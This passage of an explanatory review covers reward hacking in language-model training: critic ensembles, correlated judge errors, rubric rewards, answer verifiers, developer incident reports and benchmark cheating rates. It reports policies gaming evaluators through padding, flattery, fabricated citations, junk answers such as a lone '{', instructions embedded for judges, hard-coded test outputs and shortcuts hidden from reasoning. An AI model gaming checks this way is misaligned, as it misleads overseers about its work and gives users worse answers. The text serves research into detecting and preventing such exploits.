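The drug-patent simulation also produced a patch that did address the mechanism behind the exploit. Under American law, a drug company's patent lawsuit could delay a cheaper generic version for 30 months, and companies could obtain several such delays for one product. The first patch in the simulation limited the number of delays, as Congress had done in 2003 when it allowed only one per generic application. A company could not get around that limit by rewording its plan, as it could with a rule against plans that openly mention delaying a competitor.

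When Liu and colleagues left loopholes open and multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes by up to 20, the policy took longer to find its first loophole but still rediscovered most of those that the historical amendments had closed.

The policy in these simulations could read every patch, which makes it easier to follow a patch's wording while keeping the mechanism of the exploit. In the counselling experiments, only the models that wrote and applied the penalties could see them, so the policy had to learn from its rewards which replies lost points. Those penalties could still be just as superficial, since a rule against opening with "Okay" leaves the policy free to open with "Nice", and whether the reply improves depends on the rest of it.

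## Scoring with several critics at once

A developer who doubts that any single repair will be complete can keep the old critic and add others to form an ensemble. If each of two critics overrates 5% of bad outputs and their errors are independent, both overrate only 0.25% of them, so a policy that needs high scores from both has much less to exploit. If both overrate the same 5%, the second critic doesn't reduce what the policy can exploit.

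### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

There are three common ways to combine the scores C₁(y), …, C_k(y) that k critics give an output y:

mean: M(y) = [C₁(y) + … + C_k(y)] / k

minimum: min{ C₁(y), …, C_k(y) }

variance-penalised: M(y) − λ · V(y)

Here V(y) is the variance of the k scores, and λ sets how much disagreement counts against an output.

Under the minimum rule, an output passes a given threshold only if every critic's score does. The rule's blind spot therefore contains only outputs that are in every critic's blind spot. The mean doesn't guarantee this, because one critic's large error can outweigh moderate scores from the others.

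To see the difference, add a fourth answer to the earlier example, one that supports a false claim with a fabricated citation:

| Answer | True reward | Critic A | Critic B | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised (λ = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and plain | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Padded | 4 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Flattering | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Fabricated citation | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

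With only the first three answers, each critic alone would pick a bad one, but the minimum and the variance penalty both avoid the critics' separate blind spots and pick the plain answer. The mean still picks the flattering answer, because B's 9 outweighs A's 6. Once the policy can also fabricate a citation, all three rules pick the fabrication, because the critics share that blind spot. The fabrication's true reward is 1, so the ensemble now does worse than critic A alone, which would pick the padded answer (4), or critic B alone, which would pick the flattering one (3).

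Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale, which preference reward models lack. If all of A's scores were 10 points higher, the minimum would always be B's score and the flattering answer would win. To prevent this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two answers' scores in each training pair towards zero.

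### Two early tests

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first systematic test on language models, with encouraging results. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, as in the simulations described earlier, and in one version reversed 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They trained five critics on the same data, varying only the random seed for fine-tuning, which determined the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

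The experiments used best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500 and critics with 44 million parameters. With clean labels, the ensembles' final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for a single critic, and with noisy labels it was up to about 75% higher. Ensembles that used the minimum score or penalised variance between critics showed no overoptimisation, but those that used the mean did when the labels were noisy.

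In reinforcement learning, using the critics' minimum score or penalising the variance among their scores reduced overoptimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single critic needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, the variance among the five critics grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had apparently found outputs that some critics overrated.

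Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that critics built on the same pretrained model would be too alike, so they pretrained five models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 critics for each task and model size. The critics for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. Yet when two critics with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time.

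On a task of summarising Reddit posts, Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-n and had a larger critic compare the chosen summaries with the original policy's:

| Scored by | Share of comparisons won |
| --- | --- |
| A single critic, on average | 85.3% |
| Five critics with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five critics with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

More than half of the improvement required critics with different pretraining. The choice of rule for combining their scores made little difference, and the mean usually did about as well as any other.

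After reinforcement learning, the policies' outputs contained exploits that every critic in the ensemble rewarded. About half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. When the critics scored factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is hard to contradict.

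Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well when the choice between two outputs is close, but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, annotators slightly preferred longer summaries. Critics that learn this preference may all give a summary twice as long an even higher score, although their data contain few such summaries. The variance among their scores is then low where a penalty is most needed.

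The two groups may have reached different conclusions partly because they measured success differently. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the training data and score the results, so if it overrated lists, more lists counted as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues' usual evaluator had learned from the same preference data as the critics, and they found more reward hacking when they replaced it with a separate language model.

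The results in *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) are closer to the cautious view. Fu and Xue trained eight expert networks inside one critic and then merged their weights. When four or six experts were active during training, the merged critic generally led to higher gold scores than four separate critics combined by any of the three rules, but the gold score still declined after reaching a peak.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

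Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each critic's error into a part c that all the critics share and a part u that is its own. If these parts are independent, the error of the mean over J critics has variance

Var(c) + Var(u) / J.

Adding critics reduces only the part of the error that they don't share. If half of each critic's error variance is shared, using five critics instead of one reduces the standard deviation of the error by 23%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by 29%.

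Disagreement between critics depends only on u, so a variance penalty does nothing about c. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the critics' scores alone can reveal a shared error. If an output's true reward were seven points higher and every critic's error seven points lower, the scores would not change. Two scores of 8 are therefore just as consistent with an excellent answer as with the fabricated citation. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs either evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a verified answer, or further assumptions about the errors.

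*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models from different training runs mitigates reward hacking, and derives how quickly the benefit grows. But an average over many runs converges on whatever the runs have in common, so if they all learn to overrate length, the average will too.

In a small test, Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Averaging the judges' scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average. None of the other ways they tried to combine the scores, including taking the minimum and penalizing variance, clearly differed from averaging. Averaging picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. A very weak model generated the answers, so these results may not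 carry over to stronger models.

### Four evaluators on school mathematics

School mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can compare an ensemble's reward with real accuracy throughout training. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on such problems without giving it the answers. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". When the model evaluated its own solutions, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when training used the true answers.

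When Rentschler and Roberts kept training, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, with the final answer repeated many times or declared to be "the only logical conclusion".

They next averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had again found patterns of reasoning that led most of the evaluators to accept wrong answers.

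The exploits earned high rewards even though averaging logarithms gives extra weight to a firm objection, which makes the result more telling. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the ordinary average is 75%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 31%. Rentschler and Roberts did not test using the minimum, which would have given a single objection even more weight.

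Giving one evaluator a few correct answers helped much more than adding three evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts showed a single evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This fits Afrin and Shihab's proof that detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

### How often language models err together

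Whether an ensemble helps thus depends on how many errors its members share. Raw agreement is a misleading measure, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. If two independent models each answer 90% of questions correctly, both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. A chance-corrected measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

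If the two models match on 91% of questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. A value of 0 means they match as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always match.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers. They applied it to 130 language models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

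Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend by a simpler method. When two of the 71 models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models that shared a developer or an architecture made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even after allowing for both factors.

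Random guessing is too low a baseline, however, because almost every model tends to pick certain wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore used other models' answers to estimate how likely models were to pick each wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, models still shared more errors than this corrected baseline predicted. The average κ was 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. Choosing dissimilar models therefore reduced the correlation between their errors but did not make the errors independent.

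Other studies have measured judge models directly. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, their mean error varies as much as that of

k / [1 + (k − 1) · ρ]

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that choose the better of two responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) tested judges of product labels for online shops.

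| Study and judges | Number of judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*, varied models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the 94% predicted for independent judges. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even when they used the correct answers. The product-label panel outperformed each of its members, so correlated judges can still be worth combining.

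Hossain and colleagues found that adding weaker judges can make a panel more diverse but less accurate. Errors by leading models were almost uncorrelated with those of small open models (an average correlation of 0.07). A mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a second dataset, which covered safety, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

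All these figures measure errors on fixed sets of items. Training a policy selects for the judge errors that raise its reward. With an ensemble, those are mostly errors the judges share, so the number of equivalent independent judges probably overstates the protection the ensemble provides.

Experiments by Yue and Vance suggest that errors shared by several judges also spread further than errors specific to one. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The students had mostly memorised those errors one question at a time, but the judges' shared doubt about the capitals of former states spread to capitals that never appeared in training. Averaging the judges' scores here would mainly have removed errors that did little harm beyond the training questions.

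### What a replacement critic inherits

The same correlations give a rough idea of what happens when a developer replaces one critic with another. If both err on a share p of items and their errors have correlation ρ, the new critic repeats a share

p + ρ · (1 − p)

of the old one's mistakes. The three leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were wrong on about 8% of pairs, with a correlation of 0.56. Replacing one with another would therefore preserve about 60% of the mistakes and exchange the other 40% for new ones. With independent errors, only 8% would persist. For the ten small open models, about half would persist, although much of that overlap arises simply because they err so often. On these figures, persistence is at least as likely as relocation.

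The estimate may be too pessimistic for exploits, because training favours outputs that the old critic overrates by an unusually large margin, and another critic may not overrate them as much. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, critics with different pretraining gave much lower scores to the outputs that one critic had ranked first. Critics that shared its pretraining also overrated those outputs, which suggests that a replacement built on the same base model would leave more of the old exploits in place.

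More preference data may not fully remove the biases a critic inherits from its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that critics built on Llama tended to favour words associated with agency, while those built on Gemma tended to favour words associated with communion (social connection). Large amounts of preference data overcame some of these biases. But in one type of critic, designed to preserve more of the base model's language abilities, a marked difference remained after more than 630,000 preferences.

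Critics may also favour the writing styles of particular models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports significant correlations between critics' scores and the styles of individual language models, and warns that an unlucky pairing of critic and policy could inflate rewards. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judge models they tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A critic built on the same base model as the policy is therefore risky, since it may accept the mistakes the policy is most likely to make.

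Choosing a different base model reduces that risk but makes the blind spots more likely to move, as in the swap between Qwen and Llama critics that Wang, Du and colleagues tested.

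## Replacing preference models with rubrics, judges and checkable answers

Even preference models built on different base models may reward the same superficial features, because they all learn from people's choices. A developer can also switch to another kind of evaluator. Rubrics, judge models and verifiers produce their scores in other ways, and each leaves something different unchecked:

| Evaluator | What raises the score | What it leaves unchecked | Example of an exploit |
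| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference model | Features that went with people's approval | Whether those features make this output any better | Padding, because people tended to choose longer answers |
| Rubric | Meeting the written criteria | Whatever its authors didn't write down | A false claim that no criterion penalises |
| Judge model | Anything that makes the model return a good verdict | Whether the model read the output correctly | A lone "{" that the judge marks as a correct answer |
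| Verifier | Passing the test or matching the known answer | Everything outside the test | A program that prints the expected outputs without computing them |

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark of programming tasks in which coding agents could hard-code the expected outputs or edit the test files. A judge model detected unambiguous cases of this very well, and extra tests that the agents hadn't seen added little. A learned judge can therefore cover part of what a verifier leaves unchecked, although it has blind spots of its own.

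A policy trained on a rubric can exploit the judge's misreadings and the rubric's omissions. A better judge should misread less often, but it can't supply the missing criteria.

### One set of rubrics, two judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the misreadings and the missing criteria separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini applied the rubrics in half of the main runs, and GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and costs more to run, applied them in the other half. Within each subject, nothing else differed between the runs.

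A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues picked out the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

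| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training.

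A developer without a panel could have noticed the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as a policy really improves. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they stopped converging within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, but the training score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

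To see which mistakes the policies exploited, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain 53,447 cases where a judge had wrongly marked a criterion as met, then grouped the explanations. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training.

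Here the blind spots seem to have shrunk without moving. But the categories are broad, and two judges could misread entirely different sentences and still produce the same percentages. Both judges also come from OpenAI, so they may share more of their mistakes than models from different developers would.

### What no criterion mentions

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the trained policy's answers with those of the original model. When the panel had the rubric, it preferred the medical policy trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

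The weighting of the rubrics may explain why. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that require the judge to check that a claim is true or that something unwanted is absent. Training raised the share of the first kind that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, and lowered the share of the second kind from 51.6% to 49.6%. Given the weights, the rise adds about 13 points out of 100 to the reward, and the decline subtracts about 0.2. Such a reward does little to discourage adding material, and the answers did become much longer, with more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational, since they did not train on rubrics with different weights.

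The better judge helped here too, reducing the loss in quality by more than half. In the comparisons without a rubric, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with GPT-OSS-120B and by 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, and by 0.31 and 1.65 on science questions. By this measure, the model was still worse than before training, even with the better judge.

The measure has its own weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts only on individual criteria, and models that compare whole answers may penalize length more than a patient would. They also ran each combination of judge and subject only once.

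If missing criteria are the problem, the natural remedy is to add them. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects before training, as Dai and colleagues did with their adversary.

### Training on a random part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the rubric itself unchanged but drop a random share of its criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

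They trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much to use, served as the gold judge. Every 20 steps, both judges graded answers to questions from benchmarks that the policy had not trained on. For the largest model, the results were:

| Training questions | Criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Mean gold score, steps 400–600 | Criteria credited by the training judge alone |
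| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medical | about half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science | about half | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

With the full rubric, the gold score peaked between steps 200 and 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. Late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and in science every one hit the length limit. Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. It barely changed the peak score, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from it, but finding the peak requires the expensive gold judge.

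Randomly dropping rubric criteria probably leaves the blind spots in place. If each criterion is dropped with probability f, a response's expected lead over its group's average score is 1 − f times its lead under the full rubric, and GRPO removes such constant factors. A false claim that no criterion penalises also goes unpenalised under any subset of the criteria.

Dropout adds noise, and it adds the most to responses whose lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of shortcuts more than broad improvement, though they offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

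Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropping criteria at random. If three criteria all ask for a clear structure and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises that to one time in two, and it gave better results in both subjects and at every model size. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the responses in a group, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged (27.0 against 28.2 on the medical benchmark). Yang and colleagues ran each condition once, so differences of a point or two could be chance. The science result is harder to attribute to chance because some benefit appeared at all three model sizes.

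Neither research group knew its judge's errors in advance, so it is hard to say whether any of those errors moved. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead plant known biases in a judge and watch when the policy begins to exploit them. They analyse how easily a policy discovers each bias and how much the policy can exploit it. These two properties resemble the two rates that Lyu and colleagues multiplied. Researchers could use this setup to remove one planted bias and see which of the others the policy exploits instead.

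### Comparing answers with a known solution

In mathematics, a program can often use fixed rules to compare the policy's final answer with the correct one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs of this kind. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, so they gave a policy very little to exploit. But they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, for example because "3 hours" didn't match "180 minutes". They rejected a larger share of correct answers when a stronger model had written them.

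These rejections are not blind spots, but they waste training data and can hold a policy back. A language model can recognise that 3 hours and 180 minutes are the same. Huang and colleagues therefore gave every answer that the rules rejected to a small judge model for a second opinion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with three versions of this set-up and measured its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks at its best point:

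| Source of reward | Accuracy | Reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules alone | 55.0% | none seen |
| Rules, then an off-the-shelf judge | 57.3% | none seen |
| Rules, then the same judge after fine-tuning | 55.6% | after about 450 iterations |

Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate on a fixed test. Among the answers the rules had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But in training, the policy learned to answer with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, and the reward rose sharply while accuracy collapsed. Lyu and colleagues saw the same mismatch between test accuracy and resistance to exploits when they compared two judges.

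This was possible because Huang and colleagues gave rejected answers a second evaluation. An output passes if either evaluator accepts it, so a "{" could pass even though the rules alone would never have accepted it. The combination therefore has every blind spot of both evaluators, which is the opposite of the effect of taking the minimum of two scores.

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of junk answer on 471 problems. For six of them, the share that the judge accepted was:

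| Junk answer | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening that asserts the answer is correct | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Empty symbols, such as "{" | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Explanation in place of an answer | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| Web formatting code | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| Embedded instructions to the judge | 5.3% | 16.1% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |

Fine-tuning halved how often the judge accepted gibberish but made its other five weaknesses worse. Gibberish was still one of the two patterns exploited by the policy trained on the fine-tuned judge, while the policy trained on the off-the-shelf judge never used it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find the off-the-shelf judge's flaws, and warn that stronger ones might. The planted patterns in the study by Lyu and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the policy may never have happened to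 write enough gibberish to learn from it.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a judge easier to fool. xVerify, a judge fine-tuned by other researchers, was more accurate than the one Huang and colleagues had trained, and its 3-billion-parameter version accepted each of the six patterns at most 1.1% of the time. xVerify gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, so a junk answer has no reasoning to disrupt. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy on it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of an independent judge's score throughout. This fits the creative-writing results of Raychev and colleagues, whose judges mostly trained better policies when they didn't reason first. The xVerify training result comes from only one run with one such judge.

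Whether a developer needs a judge depends on how complex the answers are. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found little difference between training with rules and training with a model as the judge when answers were mostly numbers, but a large difference when they were complex mathematical expressions. For simple answers, rules alone therefore avoid the judge's blind spots with little loss in performance. But rules still check only the final answer, so a policy can earn full reward for a correct answer reached by a bad argument.

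### A critic that only chooses what to check

Most writing has no single correct answer to compare with. Even a short biography contains dozens of claims, and checking each one against a reference takes a lot of work. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to pick the claim most likely to be wrong. The policy writes a biography, the critic picks one claim, and an external tool called FactScore checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed.

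The idea comes from a simple identity. Let R(y, c) be 1 if output y passes check c and 0 if it fails. An output is entirely correct only if it passes every check, so its reward should be its worst result:

reward(y) = min over all c of R(y, c).

A perfect critic would find a failing check whenever one exists, and running that one check would give the same reward as running them all. Unlike a preference model, the critic never supplies the reward. Its errors still matter, because a false claim that it never selects for checking doesn't lower the policy's reward.

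Wu and colleagues compared several ways of training a 4-billion-parameter policy to write eight-sentence biographies. The figures are averages per biography:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Learned reward model | 21.0 | 10.0 | 67.7% |
| External check of every claim | 20.7 | 6.0 | 77.5% |
| Trained critic, external check | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
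| Frozen critic, external check | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic, random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

The external check seems to account for most of the improvement. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the policy ended up slightly worse than with no training, regardless of how well the critic chose its claims. All three methods with a real check did far better than the reward model. Training the critic added a few points over checking everything, with about a seventh as many checks.

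But random verdicts are an extreme control. They show that the verdicts must contain information, but not that the information must come from outside. Having another language model judge the chosen claims from memory, without Wikipedia, would test that, but Wu and colleagues report no such run. The proof by Afrin and Shihab and the experiment by Rentschler and Roberts remain better reasons to think an outside source matters.

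FactScore also supplied both the training verdicts and the final results. It uses a language model to break a text into claims and compare them with Wikipedia passages, so it can make mistakes. If the policy learned to exploit those mistakes, this would appear in the table as an improvement.

The check also doesn't measure what a biography leaves out. With the frozen critic, the policy achieved the highest share of correct facts by writing only about 22 facts instead of 32. Summaries in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues similarly left out numbers. With the trained critic, the number of facts fell only to about 26, and the number of correct ones stayed above its starting level.

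A frozen critic also becomes less useful as the policy learns which claims the critic tends to question. After a few rounds, 81% of the claims it challenged were true, while the trained critic's figure had reached only about 60% by round 16. The same thing happened in programming, where the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. The share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in a few rounds, while a trained critic's stayed above 39%. On a standard programming benchmark, the policy improved from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and reached 93.3% with the trained one.

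Updating the critic therefore helps when it is used to find errors and something else confirms them. This setup is more favourable than the rounds of retraining Wolf and colleagues studied, in which each new critic's own score was the reward.

### What developers report from their own training

Companies that train large models sometimes explain why they chose an evaluator or what went wrong with one. These accounts come from full-scale training, but they rarely include a comparison run in which only the evaluator changed.

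DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. For tasks such as mathematics and code, DeepSeek used rules to reward correct answers. It avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes extra resources and complicates the process. DeepSeek still used preference models for helpfulness and harmlessness, where it had no rule to apply.

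Training on rule-based rewards does not seem to stop models from cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning on rule-based rewards alone, had the highest rate of exploits, at 13.9%. R1-Zero also skipped the training on examples and preferences that most chatbots receive, so the rule-based rewards may not be the cause. But training a model on a reward that is hard to exploit does not in itself teach it to avoid exploiting other rewards later.

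In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. In its explanation that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those it already used. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its offline evaluations and small-scale trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

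This can happen even if no single critic changes. Suppose the main signal takes 2 points off a flattering answer and the users' ratings add 3. Flattery then lowers the policy's reward by 1.5 points if the main signal has 90% of the weight, but raises it by half a point if the weights are equal. The ratings had the blind spot from the start, and it became harmful only when they gained enough weight. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the new signal.

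*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes another unintended effect. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly less often, but took a larger share of them without mentioning it.

An exploit can persist after the evaluator that rewarded it is replaced. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the AI-risk research institute MIRI, summarises an account OpenAI published in April 2026. Some of OpenAI's models had learned in training to bring up creatures such as goblins, and OpenAI then used their outputs to fine-tune new models. As a result, several models brought up creatures excessively. Replacing the evaluator would not have removed a behaviour that the new models learned from the old models' text.

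### Low rates of cheating in some recent models

Some of the newest models rarely exploit an evaluator, at least on one public test. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a benchmark for reward hacking. It measures how often an AI agent games the evaluation of a task without doing the task as intended. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported these rates:

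| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The models at the top and bottom of the table had the same opportunities to cheat, but their rates differ by a factor of almost 80. This is hard to reconcile with the view that training always moves cheating elsewhere and leaves the total about the same. Whatever OpenAI and Anthropic did appears to have greatly reduced this kind of behaviour.

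The improvement did not necessarily come from a better critic. The benchmark tests finished models, so it can't show whether the evaluators that trained them improved. A developer could have closed gaps in its rewards, but it could also have taught the model not to take shortcuts it recognizes. In that case, the model would exploit the critics' blind spots less, even though they could be as large as ever.

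Removing the blind spots would require a cheating rate well below 0.8%. At that rate, an agent that met a hundred opportunities to cheat each day would still cheat at least once on more than half of all days. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan as saying that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents meet these opportunities many times a day.

The average also covers only 25 scenarios. A model that cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 averages 0.8%, the same as a model that cheats 0.8% of the time in each. The first model may have a serious weakness in one type of task, and a user who works mainly on such tasks would see it often.

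More runs would give a more precise rate for these 25 scenarios but not for situations outside them, where an exploit may have moved. The designers could only include shortcuts they had thought of, and developers can train against the kinds of shortcut in public benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated 0% of the time on Thaman's tasks. On Gray Swan's scenarios, two later and more capable models from the same developer each cheated 4.1% of the time. The two tests covered different models, so this does not mean that Anthropic's models got worse, but the 0% on the earlier test would have been a poor forecast of the later results.

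## Image and video generators

Developers also train image and video generators on learned reward models, and people can often see the resulting exploits at a glance. Some image reward models score how attractive a picture is, while others check whether it contains the right objects. Switching between these two kinds is a bigger change than switching between two preference models for text.

### Training a generator on an image score

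A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each of a few dozen steps, guided each time by a text prompt, until an image remains. Most of these models work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and convert it to pixels at the end.

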